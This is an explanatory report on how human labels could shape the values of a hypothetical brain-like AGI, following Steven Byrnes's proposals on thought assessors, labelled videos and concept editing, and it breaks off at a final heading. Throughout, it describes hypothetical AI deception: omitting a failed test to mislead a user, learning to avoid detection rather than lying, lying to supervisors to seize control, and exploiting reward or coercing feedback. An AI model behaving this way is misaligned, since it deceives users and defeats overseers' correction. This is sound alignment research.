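# How human labels reach the right internal thoughts in a brain-like learner

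## Why a late label may not reach the thought behind an action

Credit assignment is the problem of working out what a learning system should change when it receives a reward, punishment or correction. By then the system has usually done and represented many things, only some of which are related to the outcome. The problem is harder when the correction is a label (a human verdict on something the system did or saw), because people mostly judge finished work, often long after the system has stopped thinking about it.

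The brain-like learner in this report is hypothetical. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, studies how an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might work if it learned by algorithms similar to the brain's. It would build a model of its surroundings, plan with that model, train on reward and keep learning for as long as it ran. Byrnes thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, use a different class of algorithm, so evidence from them applies to a brain-like learner only by analogy.

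### One report and six hours

Suppose that at 10:00 a brain-like system forms a plan to mislead its user into believing a product is sound by leaving a failed test out of a report. It sends the report at 10:05 and turns to other work. At 16:00 a person who has checked the test records labels the report "dishonest".

| Time | Event | What is active in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The system forms the plan | The user's question, the failed test, the wording of the draft, the benefit the system expects, and the idea that the user will believe something false |
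| 10:05 | The system sends the report | The finished text, the user's address, the act of sending; perhaps the misleading purpose, perhaps not |
| 10:05 to 16:00 | The system does other work | Whatever that work requires |
| 16:00 | The person labels the report | The label, the person who gave it, the report as a finished document, and the task that the label interrupted |

The person wants the label to lower the value of one item in the 10:00 row, the idea that the user will believe something false. That idea may not be active at 16:00. It may have stopped being active by 10:05, since a system can send a finished draft without reconsidering why it wrote the draft that way.

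### The learner in Byrnes's terms

An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains Byrnes's model of the brain for general readers. The model divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part is mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and it produces little of use at birth. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution fixed most of its wiring, and it supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning part. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write most of the steering part as ordinary code.

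The learning part contains the world-model, a large, unlabelled store of concepts and predictions that the system uses to understand its surroundings. Byrnes uses "thought" for whatever part of the world-model is active at a given moment, including perceptions, memories, ideas and plans. A thought assessor is a learned function that takes the current thought as input and outputs a score, such as an estimate of how much the current plan involves deceiving someone. Another assessor estimates valence, the overall value of the thought. The higher the valence, the more likely the system is to pursue the thought rather than drop it and try another.

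According to Asterisk, an assessor learns to predict one particular signal from the steering part. It may start with inputs from many neurons in the learning part. Connections that improve the prediction stay, and the rest weaken. Byrnes suggests that a brain has hundreds or thousands of these assessors. As a first approximation, he says, the credit goes to whatever thought is active when the signal arrives. If someone eats a new kind of cake and finds it sweet, the concept of eating that cake becomes linked to sweetness because it was active when the taste arrived. In the case of the report, this rule gives the credit to the 16:00 row of the table.

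A programmer can easily write "when the label 'dishonest' arrives, send a reward of −1", but the instruction "lower the valence of misleading the user" needs an address for the concept, and no such address exists when the programmer writes the code. The system forms the concept later, from its own experience, as a pattern of connections with no name attached. Asterisk illustrates the same difficulty with a person who feels shame after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The steering part must produce the bad feeling, yet it contains no concept of a scientist and has no information on which neurons will come to represent one.

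Inspecting the trained system is of limited help, because researchers would have to find the relevant pattern among a vast number of others while the system kept changing. The system's nearest concept to misleading someone, for example, might also differ from the human one. If it has never formed any such concept, a label can't make the thought of misleading someone unattractive to it.

Byrnes's account of the anatomy is speculative. Asterisk, which is sympathetic to it, says its details are far from validated. But the difficulty with the report does not depend on those details. Any learner faces this difficulty if its concepts form during training and its reward comes from code that doesn't refer to them.

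### The right moment and the right representation

Temporal credit assignment means working out which earlier moment a later outcome or verdict should change. For the report, that moment is 10:00. Structural credit assignment means working out which of the representations active at one moment should change. At 10:00 the system is also representing a failed test, a user's question and some sentences of prose, and the person objects to none of these. A label that arrived the instant the plan formed would solve the temporal problem but not the structural one.

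Some simple algebra shows why. Let an assessor compute its score V as a weighted sum of the active concepts:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here xᵢ is 1 when concept i is active and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ is how much that concept contributes to the score. When a signal reveals an error δ in the score, the usual learning rule changes each weight by αδxᵢ, where α is the learning rate, a small number. With an error of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weights of all five items in the 10:00 row fall by 0.1. The system's aversion to this user's questions and to failed tests therefore grows as much as its aversion to misleading people.

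Further experience can separate the five. If the same user asks about failed tests on other days and the system answers honestly, the question occurs without the label and the question's weight recovers. But the assessor can also settle on the wrong concept, because once it predicts a signal well, the error disappears and it stops learning to credit other concepts. Byrnes calls this a "finders keepers" property and relates it to blocking in animal conditioning, where a cue that already predicts an outcome prevents learning about a second cue. If every "dishonest" label so far has followed a question from one particular user, the assessor may come to rely on the user and learn almost nothing about deception. Labels on other people's conduct may also teach a system to recognise deception without making it averse to deceiving anyone itself, which is known as the first-person problem.

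### Temporal-difference learning and eligibility traces

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from reward, has a standard method for the timing problem. Temporal-difference learning compares each estimate of value with the estimate one step later and treats the later one as better informed. The temporal-difference error is

δ(t) = r(t+1) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

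V(t) is the system's estimate at step t of the reward still to come, and V(t+1) is its estimate one step later. The reward received between the two steps is r(t+1). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. δ(t) is positive when things turn out better than the system expected at step t and negative when they turn out worse. Some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely parallels this error, which is one reason to take the rule seriously as a model of brains. Byrnes suspects that the brain's version predicts the next reward rather than the sum of all future rewards, but the two are equivalent when the only reward is a single verdict at the end of a task.

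Taken alone, the error corrects only the step just before it. An eligibility trace extends its reach. This is a fading record of recent activity that lets a late signal still change what was active earlier:

eᵢ(t) = γλeᵢ(t−1) + xᵢ(t)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αδ(t)eᵢ(t)

The trace of concept i at step t is eᵢ(t). The concept's activity, xᵢ(t), adds to the trace. The trace-decay parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, and the product γλ is the fraction of the trace that remains after each step. The arrow means that the expression on its right replaces the old weight wᵢ. The learning rate α and the error δ(t) are as before.

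Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, show how synapses, the connections between neurons, could carry out the same computation. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active together, they set a chemical flag there, and the flag decays. The strength w of the synapse then changes at the rate

dw/dt = e(t)M(t)

where e(t) is the strength of the flag and M(t) is a "third factor" such as a burst of dopamine. If M(t) is zero, the flag fades and nothing changes. If it is negative, the synapse weakens.

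In the basic version of this rule, the third factor is one signal broadcast to a great many synapses at once, so the flags alone determine which synapses change. This assigns structural credit crudely, because everything recently active carries a flag. Gerstner and colleagues also describe more selective rules. Backpropagation, the usual training method for artificial neural networks, gives each neuron its own error signal but requires finely tuned feedback connections from the output. Another rule multiplies the broadcast signal by an attention signal specific to each neuron. Neither rule would recover the 10:00 plan on its own. The attention signal would have to pick out the right neurons, and the flags on their synapses would have to last until 16:00.

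### How fast a trace fades

A trace decays by a fixed factor at each time step. With one-second steps, a trace that keeps 0.9 of its strength per step falls to 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, of its original strength after 30 seconds. A trace that keeps 0.999 per step fades much more slowly, but over the 21,600 seconds from 10:00 to 16:00 it still falls to 0.999²¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 4×10⁻¹⁰.

A larger learning rate cannot make up for the plan's small trace, because it would enlarge every other change as well. Activity from one minute before the label still has a trace of about 0.94, more than two billion times the plan's.

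Slower decay spreads credit to unrelated activity. To have half its strength left after six hours, a trace must retain about 0.99997 of its strength each second. Every concept active during the day then still has a substantial trace at 16:00. If activity were equally strong throughout, the minute from 10:00 to 10:01 would receive about 0.2 per cent of the credit spread over the six hours, and the rest would go to work unrelated to the report. Gerstner and colleagues illustrate this problem with a baby who reaches for a bottle three times, taking about a second each time, and succeeds only on the third. A trace much shorter than a second disappears before the reward arrives, while one that lasts much longer strengthens the two failed reaches nearly as much as the successful one. They conclude that a trace for learning actions should last about as long as an elementary action, between 200 milliseconds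 and 2 seconds.

Laboratory measurements agree with that estimate, at least in the striatum. Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014) studied slices of the mouse nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum involved in learning from reward. They used a laser to release the neurotransmitter glutamate at single dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions on which many synapses sit, and made the neuron fire just afterwards. They triggered dopamine release with a separate flash of light at a chosen delay. In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, they report that dopamine promoted spine growth only if it came 0.3 to 2 seconds after the glutamate.

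A doctoral thesis of the same title by the first author, Sho Yagishita (栁下), gives the individual delays. The experiments tested dopamine at times from one second before stimulation began to five seconds after. The effect peaked at 0.6 seconds, and only the delays of 0.6 and 1 second differed significantly from stimulation without dopamine. Only the stimulated spine grew, so the mechanism is specific to place as well as time. Each spine went through fifteen rounds of stimulation, so the result is not evidence of learning from a single event. Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020) restate the window as "only a few seconds" in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*.

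Other parts of the brain have longer windows. In the experiments that Gerstner and colleagues review, noradrenaline could still strengthen synapses in the cortex after 5 seconds but not after 10, and in the hippocampus dopamine still had a strengthening effect after one minute but not after thirty. A flag of about an hour exists too, but its known role is to stabilise changes that a synapse has already made. All of these fall short of six hours. (Taste aversion, in which illness changes the value of a flavour from hours before, is a special case with machinery of its own.)

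An artificial system need not have any of these limits. Its designers could store a complete record of its activity and, when the label arrived, look up what was happening at 10:00. The record wouldn't fade, but someone or something would still have to pick the moment, and then the thought. Byrnes supposes, very roughly, that an AGI running at human speed might have ten thoughts a second. At that rate, it would have about 216,000 thoughts between the plan and the label. The record would also describe the world-model as it was at 10:00, and the system would have kept learning for six hours by the time the label arrived at 16:00.

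### What repetition can do

Temporal-difference learning can bridge long delays without a long trace. Once the step just before a reward has gained value, it can serve as a substitute reward for the step before it, and over many repetitions value spreads back to the first step.

We can divide the day of the report into five steps: planning, sending, other work, a request for the test records, and a wait for the verdict. Suppose the label counts as a reward of −1, all values start at zero, and α is 0.1, γ is 1 and λ is 0, so there are no traces. On the first day, only the value of the wait changes, to −0.1. On the second day, the value of the request for records changes to −0.01. The value of planning first changes on the fifth day, to −0.00001, and reaches about −0.57 after fifty identical days. So the method works for a routine that recurs in the same form with the same result. Long traces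 would speed it up, though they would fade as already described.

A rare label gets little of this benefit, because one "dishonest" label on one report is a single repetition. Even if such labels recurred, their value would have to travel back through an afternoon of other work, which looks the same after an honest report as after a misleading one. Suppose that one report in a hundred is dishonest and that people catch every case. The value of "other work" then settles near −0.01, the average over all those afternoons. The learner passes this same value back to both honest and dishonest planning, so it no longer distinguishes them.

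A late label could still reach the plan behind an action if some trace of the plan stayed active until the label arrived. Byrnes thinks brains rely on something like this over short periods. His example is a person who feels cold downstairs and goes up to fetch a sweater. The idea of putting on the sweater stays active until the person feels warm, so learning can link the warmth directly to that idea without working back through the climb.

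This doesn't help with the misleading plan if the system drops it at 10:05. Something else might persist, such as a concern about whether anyone will check the records. The label would then act on that concern and could teach the system to avoid getting caught, which Byrnes thinks tends to produce a more skilful liar. A person in the same position would probably think back to the morning when accused. Such reactivation, in which an earlier representation becomes active again, would at least give the label something to act on, although the memory might be of the report and not of the reason for writing it.

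The same three questions therefore apply to any method that is supposed to carry a human verdict to the right thought:

- What bridges the delay? A lasting trace, a stored record and a reactivated memory are all candidates, and so is an arrangement in which the label comes early enough to leave no delay.
- What selects the intended thought from everything else that was active with it?
- What must people know about the system's insides? The answer could be nothing at all, or it could be the exact location of a concept in a world-model that is still changing.

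## Training on labelled videos

A label can reach a thought in time if people provide it before the system can act on that thought. Byrnes has proposed doing this by showing a brain-like AGI videos in which people have labelled deception, for example. One part of the system would learn to recognise deception. When the system later considered a misleading plan of its own, that part would score the plan immediately.

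Byrnes published the proposal in 2022, in an introductory series on the safety of brain-like AGI, and last revised it in January 2026. In the revision, he kept the steps of the scheme but expressed less confidence. He had been "pretty optimistic" that programmers could make an AGI value an abstract concept such as human flourishing, and he now finds it "pretty plausible". He presents the scheme as brainstorming, and once called a version of it lousy but with more than zero chance of working.

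### The proposal step by step

With human flourishing as the target, the scheme runs as follows:

1. The system watches a large number of videos.
2. People label the videos second by second. They mark the moments that show a good example of human flourishing, and also the moments when someone speaks the words "human flourishing".
3. The labels train a thought assessor. Its input is whatever is active in the world-model at that second, and it learns to predict the label.
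4. The programmers put the system to work and use the assessor's output as reward. The more strongly a thought activates the assessor, the more reward the system gets for thinking it.

After step 4, a plan gains valence when the system expects it to lead to flourishing, so the system tends to pursue such plans. An assessor for deception would work the same way, except that it would lower a plan's valence. In the example of the misleading report, the idea that the user will believe something false would activate this assessor at 10:00, and the plan would lose valence before the system sent anything.

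Byrnes expects training to link the assessor most strongly to the system's concept of flourishing, if it has one, and less strongly to related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom. Nobody would have to find the concept of flourishing inside the system first.

He would train several assessors. Some would score safety, for example whether a plan is helpful, deceives or hurts anyone, or interferes with the system's learning process. Others might score progress on a task, such as designing a better solar panel. He also suggests about 30,000 assessors, one for each word in the dictionary, that contribute nothing to the reward and are there to give programmers a rough picture of what the system is thinking about.

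Adding up the scores would probably be a mistake. Suppose one plan scores 10 for helpfulness and −4 for honesty, while another scores 3 and 2. The dishonest plan wins by 6 to 5. Byrnes would prefer a formula with strongly diminishing returns, so that a very high score on one measure can't make up for a terrible score on another, or a minimum score for each measure. With a minimum of 0 for honesty, the second plan would win.

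### Why most of the delay disappears

In a labelled video, the label arrives while the system is perceiving the scene. Suppose Alice hides a repair bill and then tells Bob that her car has never been in an accident. If the system follows the story, its concept of deception is active as she speaks, which is also when the label arrives. The learning rule therefore needs no long eligibility trace or reactivated memory. Annotators react a little late, but they can label the footage before the system sees it and move each label to the right frame.

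The label has to come when the system understands the scene, which may not be when the event happens on screen. In many films the audience learns only at the end that a character lied at the beginning. If an annotator who knows the ending labels the lie where it occurs, a system watching for the first time would still believe the character. Its concept of deception would be inactive, and the label would attach to another active concept, perhaps friendliness. Annotators could instead label the later scene in which the lie is revealed, or show the system the film twice and label the lie on the second viewing.

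### Flourishing, or the words for it

Good timing doesn't solve the structural problem, because the label applies to everything that is active at that second. Byrnes raised this himself in a later, shorter version of the scheme, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He asked how anyone would know that the neural activity represents human flourishing, rather than a person saying the words "human flourishing" or a person saying them in a YouTube video.

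A learner with two features is enough to show the difficulty. Let F be active when a clip shows flourishing, and S when someone in it speaks the words. As before, the assessor's score is the sum of the weights of the active features. After each clip, the delta rule changes the weight of every active feature by αδ, where the error δ is the label minus the score.

Both weights start at zero and α is 0.1. Suppose flourishing and the words occur together in every clip, and every clip is labelled 1. On the first clip the score is 0 and the error is 1, so both weights rise to 0.1. On the second the score is 0.2 and the error is 0.8, so both rise to 0.18. After n clips each weight equals 0.5(1 − 0.8ⁿ), which is about 0.45 after ten clips and 0.49 after twenty. As each weight approaches 0.5, their sum approaches 1, the assessor's predictions approach the labels, and learning slows to a stop.

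The even split comes from the starting point, since any two weights that add up to 1 predict these labels equally well. The "finders keepers" property applies here too. If earlier training had brought S to 0.6 while F was still at 0, each would rise by 0.2 to remove the remaining error, ending at 0.8 for S and 0.2 for F.

If an assessor's two weights are both 0.5, it gives the same score to a plan that improves people's lives without anyone commenting on it and a plan that plays a recording of the phrase in an empty room, even though the recording is much easier to arrange.

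People can correct this with contrast clips, in which one feature appears without the other. Suppose they add clips where someone speaks the words but nobody is flourishing, and label them 0. The only weights that fit both kinds of clip are 1 for F and 0 for S. The table shows how the weights change from 0.5 each as the system alternates between a words-only clip and a clip with both features.

| Pairs of clips | Weight of F | Weight of S |
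|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Each words-only clip lowers S. The score on the next clip with both features is then below 1, and the correction raises both weights. The following words-only clip lowers S again but leaves F unchanged. Clips of flourishing without the words, labelled 1, would have the same result.

But the labels have to follow the right feature. In Byrnes's version, annotators also mark the moments when someone speaks the words, presumably because hearing the phrase brings the concept to mind. In the two-feature example, this backfires if words-only clips have the label 1 and flourishing never appears without the words, because the weights then move to 0 for F and 1 for S.

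Contrast clips can rule out a competing explanation only if someone has thought of it and can find footage that separates it from flourishing. For some explanations, no such footage can exist. Every example of flourishing in the training set is on a screen, so no clip can teach the assessor to prefer real flourishing to filmed flourishing. Similarly, if the actors playing a cheerful family in an advertisement are miserable off camera, the annotators will probably still label the scene 1, and the assessor learns to value what looks like flourishing to an annotator. More clips of this kind would only reinforce the problem.

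These limits bear on Byrnes's argument, in the same 2023 plan, that the system wouldn't alter itself simply to believe that people were flourishing. He compares it to a person who loves the moon and hears that a villain means to blow it up. That person wouldn't choose to be deluded into thinking that a paper circle taped to the ceiling was the moon, because they judge the idea by what they value now. A commenter objected that humans fail at this all the time. The argument also assumes that the system values flourishing in the first place. If its assessor learned to favor the spoken words instead, the system could judge a plan by its current values and still choose the recording.

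### From Alice's lie to the system's own

Even if the contrast clips succeed and the assessor responds to deception itself, all the footage shows other people deceiving. The system watches Alice deceive Bob, but its programmers want it to dislike deceiving anyone. Byrnes calls this gap the first-person problem. He asks whether any method can turn third-person data, such as the labelled video of Alice, into a first-person preference, such as "I don't want to be deceptive".

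He thinks the difference could be disastrous. An AGI that dislikes being deceptive is good news, but he writes that one that dislikes it when people are deceptive should be shut off before it escapes human control and kills everyone. People deceive one another constantly, so a powerful system that wanted this to stop would have a reason to control them. It might even lie to its supervisors to gain that control, if its one lie prevented many human ones.

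One could reply that first-person preferences are overrated. They contribute to much that Byrnes dislikes in human affairs, including people competing for credit, avoiding blame and excusing harm they merely allowed. The alternative is a system that has impersonal preferences about how the future should turn out and would act on them without special concern for its own part.

Byrnes still prefers first-person preferences for early AGIs. He wants such a system to treat a bad event it caused as much worse than one it had nothing to do with. This should make it cautious, and inclined to do nothing when in doubt. He also thinks the distinction is fairly hard to evade. If someone builds a robot that robs banks and then blames the robot, everyone, including the builder, knows that the builder is responsible.

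An aversion to deception may not extend to the system's own deception. It would if a thought's valence were a simple weighted sum over its active concepts, since the concept of deception is active in both cases. But in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), Byrnes distinguishes people's thoughts about a thing from self-reflective thoughts, in which they picture themselves in relation to it, and the two can differ in valence. Someone who ought to get up finds the softness of the pillow appealing, but may not like the thought of themselves lying in bed all morning. By the same reasoning, a system could be repelled by "Alice deceives Bob" but attracted to "I tell my supervisor the tests went well".

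Humans seem to cross this gap routinely. Byrnes gives the example of a person who notices that all their friends are wearing green lipstick and starts to want some too. Before the 2026 revision, he suggested that research on human social instincts might explain how this happens, or that interpretability tools might show how an AGI represents itself. The current version cites his 2024 work on self-models, which left him with a vague idea of a solution and little hope that it would work.

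Programmers could edit the system's thought while it watches a video. Suppose the system comes to think of itself much as people do, as an "Active Self" that wants things and acts on its wants. When it watches Alice help Bob, its world-model might contain the structure "X helps Y", with Alice as X and Bob as Y. Programmers could replace Alice with the Active Self and Bob with the supervisor, then make the resulting thought trigger positive valence. They would first have to find that structure in an unlabelled world-model, which training on labelled videos otherwise doesn't require.

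A commenter on the proposal suggested that it would be easier to show the system labelled videos of itself. The system would learn what people mean when they say that a certain AI is being honest, and then learn that it is that AI. The videos would at least show the system's own actions. But in the commenter's version, being honest means acting so that people who saw the action would call it honest, so a lie that no viewer could recognise as one would count as honest.

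### Labelling the system's own actions

If the first-person problem has no solution, Byrnes sees one fallback, which he calls scary. The system would act, and people would label what it did. The labels would concern its own actions from the start, but the system would lose the safety of learning from videos, because it might have to carry out a harmful action before learning that the action is harmful. The labels would also be delayed again, because people need time to find out what the system has done.

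The second danger is that the labels can't easily distinguish "the AGI said something dishonest" from "the AGI got caught saying something dishonest". The delta rule shows how serious this confusion is. Let D be active when the AGI says something dishonest, and C when someone catches it doing so. People label the lies they discover −1, and both D and C are active for those lies. They mistake the other lies for honest statements and label them 0, and only D is active for those.

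The only weights that fit these labels exactly are 0 for D and −1 for C. The undiscovered lies have the same effect as the words-only clips in the flourishing example, except that here they move all the weight to the wrong feature. The result is the same whether people discover nine lies in ten or one in ten. A system with these weights is strongly averse to being discovered but not to lying. If people caught every lie, the weights would settle at −0.5 each, which is better but still gives the system an incentive to hide its lies.

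Videos have an advantage here because an annotator who has followed the plot knows that Alice lied even if Bob never finds out. Labelling footage of successful lies as deception therefore helps the system distinguish lying from getting caught, and the weight moves to D. The videos can thus teach the concept of deception, but only as something other people do. Labels on the system's own actions do concern its own behaviour, but they tend to teach it the concept of getting caught instead.

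Byrnes thinks a system that wanted both to be honest and to avoid getting caught might be good enough, especially if it also held back whenever it was unsure. He still considers the approach fraught.

### Freezing the assessor or training it further

When the system is ready to move from the videos to work, the programmers have to decide what to do with the assessors. Byrnes's first suggestion is to freeze them by setting their error signals, δ, to zero, so that their weights stay the same whatever the system does.

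However, the world-model keeps changing, and the weights only have meaning in relation to it. Suppose the frozen assessor gives the system's concept of flourishing a weight of 1. Over the next year, the system learns far more about people and begins to think about their lives using newer, finer concepts. The assessor has no learned connections to these, so it gives a score of 0 to a plan that the system understands entirely through them. The pattern that used to represent flourishing might also come to represent something else, and the assessor would still reward it. In Byrnes's extreme case, the assessor ends up rewarding something random, and the AGI wipes out humanity to make paperclips.

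Freezing the assessor also doesn't stop the system's desires from changing, because step 4 uses the assessor's output as the reward, and valence keeps learning from reward for as long as the system runs. The system can still discover and exploit any mistake in the frozen assessor. In the 2026 revision of his series, Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI will eventually settle into whatever habits suit its reward function and the real world, regardless of the environment it grew up in. On that view, the videos have a lasting influence only through the assessors trained on them.

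Alternatively, the system could return to labelled videos from time to time, so that the assessors keep up with the world-model. Byrnes raises this possibility and is unsure whether freezing could work without it. Fresh labels would connect the assessors to the world-model's new concepts, but they would also pass on any error that the annotators kept making, such as labelling staged happiness as real.

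Byrnes discusses the general form of this danger in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. "Sculpting" is his word for the learning process that shapes a system's motivations to fit its reward function. If it continues long enough, the motivations tend to fit the reward function too closely, including its errors and edge cases. An AGI whose reward depended on human feedback might learn to force people to give it good feedback. Labels on old videos are harder to influence than live feedback, but a system that could reach the annotators, or choose which videos it watched, would have the same incentive. A commenter doubted that a moderate amount of sculpting would be safe, because a system can have too much and too little at the same time.

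### Generalising beyond the videos

One commenter on the proposal objected that the flourishing assessor wouldn't generalise well. The commenter argued that as the system grew more capable, people would have to work harder to judge how much flourishing its plans contained, and that after deployment they would be unable to tell whether the assessor was generalising wrongly.

Byrnes replied to the first point that his scheme doesn't require anyone to judge the system's plans, since people label only the videos. He would like people to judge the plans too if they could do so reliably, but he fears that interpretability techniques won't be good enough. Labelling only the videos spares the annotators some work, but the objection largely stands, because the assessor has to score plans unlike anything in the videos and nobody checks the scores. Byrnes agreed with the second point.

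He says things could go wrong because no possible future perfectly matches the learned concept of flourishing, and a powerful system would look for the closest match it could achieve. For example, it might take over the world and stop human society from changing, since change would make the match worse. Or it might replace people with an endless version of the computer game *The Sims*, if simulated families matched the concept better than anything it could do with real ones. He also thinks the outcome could be quite good, and says he doesn't know how to reduce his uncertainty.

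More labels may not settle such cases, because people may not know the answer. Byrnes asks what "human flourishing" would mean in a future with superintelligent octopuses and people merged with computers. No footage of that world exists, and if it did, annotators might disagree about how to label it.

He is more hopeful about detecting when the system reaches a case its training didn't cover. A simple monitoring program could look for warning signs. The assessors might become very uncertain or disagree with one another in new ways. The reward prediction error might flip between positive and negative as the system considers different aspects of one plan. The world-model might also settle into a state it would normally treat as very improbable.

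He has no good answer to what should happen next. The monitor could force the valence of the current thought below zero, so that the system drops any plan it is unsure about. This is safe as long as doing nothing is acceptable. But if the system did nothing most of the time, its programmers would probably reduce its caution until the system became useful, and the remaining caution might not be enough.

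The monitor could instead stop the system and let people inspect its thoughts and assign a value by hand. Byrnes doubts people could keep up with the interruptions.

A system that wanted to treat people well would ask them when it was unsure, without a monitor to prompt it. But the desire to ask would also be a learned motivation with unclear cases, such as when the supervisor is drunk or dead, or when the system asks a leading question.

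## Finding a concept inside the system and setting its value directly

In the labelled-video scheme, a learning rule has to find the right concept. People could instead look for the concept themselves and set its value by hand. Byrnes describes this method in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), again with human flourishing as the target:

1. Train the system until it has a concept of human flourishing.
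2. Find the pattern of neural activity that represents the concept.
3. Edit the value function, the part of the system that computes valence, so that this pattern gets a very high score. Perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero.

Byrnes expects ordinary training to accomplish step 1, because a system that has seen a lot of human language must have learned what people mean by "human flourishing". He has no strong reason to think that the plan as a whole would work, or that it would fail, and calls it the least bad plan he knows. If someone published the algorithm for a dangerous brain-like AGI tomorrow, he would propose trying more or less this plan.

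### What one edit would change

Byrnes asks the reader to imagine being, perhaps, an impressionable teenager and hearing the person they most admire say that the moon is the best thing there is. The reader comes to love the moon, spends more time looking at it, collects moon-themed trading cards and volunteers when NASA wants astronauts for a lunar trip. Nobody had to teach these enthusiasms separately, because changing the valence of one concept changed the appeal of every thought that contained it.

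Byrnes admits that loving the moon is odd. An action can be good because someone can do it, and a state of the world can be good because someone can bring it about, but the moon is not an action or a state of the world. He thinks a smart person could notice this and love the moon anyway, because reasons have to end somewhere. If a stranger says you ought to put pebbles in your ears and you keep asking why, the answers can motivate you only if they lead to something you already find appealing. Byrnes believes the brain's learning algorithm has a built-in ability to attach valence to a bare concept, and that future AGIs could plausibly have it too.

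The spread from the moon to the trading cards depends on an assumption about how thoughts get their valence. Byrnes supposes that the world-model builds thoughts out of parts, and that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted sum of the valences of its parts. The thought of a moon poster on a wall contains the moon, a poster on a wall, and a white circle on a black background. How much each part counts depends on what the person is attending to. In symbols,

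V = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where vᵢ is the valence of part i and aᵢ is its share of attention, with the shares adding up to 1. This is the assessor's weighted sum from the example of the misleading report, except that a part can now be more or less active instead of simply on or off.

The same edit can make a concept repellent. Suppose people find the system's concept of a user believing something false and set its valence to −20. The other valences in the table and the two ways of dividing attention are invented for illustration.

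| Part of the 10:00 thought | Valence before the edit | Valence after the edit | Even attention | Attention mostly on the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The failed test | −1 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The wording of the draft | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The benefit the system expects | +6 | +6 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The user will believe something false | 0 | −20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

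With even attention, the edit lowers the plan's valence from 1 to −3, so the system drops the plan. If the system is thinking mostly about the benefit, the valence only falls from 2.85 to 1.85. The edit worked as intended, but the system goes ahead because it is barely thinking about the false belief. A value below −57 would stop the plan in this case too.

A plain sum also gives the wrong value for thoughts about removing something. A moon-lover hates the idea of a supervillain blowing up the moon, even though that idea contains the moon. Byrnes suggests that the brain treats it as a thought in two steps, the moon present and then absent, and responds to the change. If the moon has a valence of +10, going from +10 to 0 feels like a loss of 10. By the same logic, the thought of correcting a user's false belief would feel like a gain. Byrnes compares this to the difference between successive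 values in temporal-difference learning, but says he is still unsure about the details.

### No delay, but a search

After the edit, the new valence applies whenever the concept becomes active, including the first time the system considers misleading anyone. Nobody has to work out at 16:00 what the system was thinking at 10:00 before labeling that thought.

The drawback is that people have to find the concept in the world-model, which the video scheme didn't require. They would at least know where to change its value, since the programmers of a brain-like AGI would have written the machinery that computes valence. An edit also leaves less room for mistakes. A misleading clip moves an assessor's weights slightly, and later clips can move them back, whereas an edit to the wrong pattern immediately gives that pattern an extreme value.

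Byrnes's first suggestion for finding the pattern is to let the system watch YouTube and record which neurons are active when a character says the words "human flourishing". The recording could pick out the spoken phrase instead of flourishing, just as the labels could in the video scheme. Suppose that researchers compare moments when someone says the phrase with other moments in the same videos, and that three patterns have these average activities:

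| Pattern | Someone says the phrase | Other moments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human flourishing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A person saying "human flourishing" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Watching a video | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The comparison rules out the video, which is equally present in both cases. But the pattern for the spoken phrase differs more between the cases than the pattern for flourishing, so researchers who chose the pattern with the largest difference would edit the wrong one.

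So Byrnes proposes that, before making the edit, researchers study when the candidate neurons are active and what they connect to. For instance, they could have the system read about a thriving town in a text that never uses the phrase, and play it a pronunciation exercise that repeats the phrase without any context. A pattern that was active during the exercise but not during the reading would be the wrong one. Like the contrast clips in the video scheme, these tests are limited to the alternatives researchers think of. Their advantage is that the system's motives don't yet depend on the answer, so researchers can discard a bad candidate and look again.

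Byrnes particularly worries that the system might not understand that the real world is real and YouTube videos are not. He thinks teaching it the difference might require some training in a robot body, which could put a careful developer at a disadvantage against competitors.

Reading out a concept the system already has might avoid the problem of the cheerful advertisement with miserable actors. A system that understood advertising might represent the actors as unhappy, so its concept of flourishing could be more accurate than the annotators' labels. But the concept would still derive from how people use the words, including their confusions.

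### Which concepts could be a target

The method works best for a concept that the world-model represents as a single unit. In a discussion of Byrnes's earlier proposal, a commenter suggested replacing human flourishing with the total subjective utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious each one is. Byrnes replied in the 2023 plan that this sounded good but was a complicated thought with several steps, and that his method probably needs an "atomic" concept. The world-model may have no single pattern for the commenter's formula that an editor could turn up or down.

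Byrnes also wants concepts with clear examples in the world, so he rejects coherent extrapolated volition, a philosophical proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He can recognise flourishing in a description of a town, but he has no idea what a world built on this proposal would look like. He associates the proposal with philosophical blog posts and thought experiments. If a system matched its plans against such a concept, the closest match might be a blog post.

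The concept "I am being corrigible and helpful" (corrigible means letting people correct you) fails for a different reason. Without very good interpretability tools, researchers could find it only by recording what was active while the system was sincerely helpful. But a system that was helpful to serve a hidden purpose would look the same from outside. This is the first-person problem again, and Byrnes chose human flourishing as his example partly to avoid it.

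### Saying the words or pointing at examples

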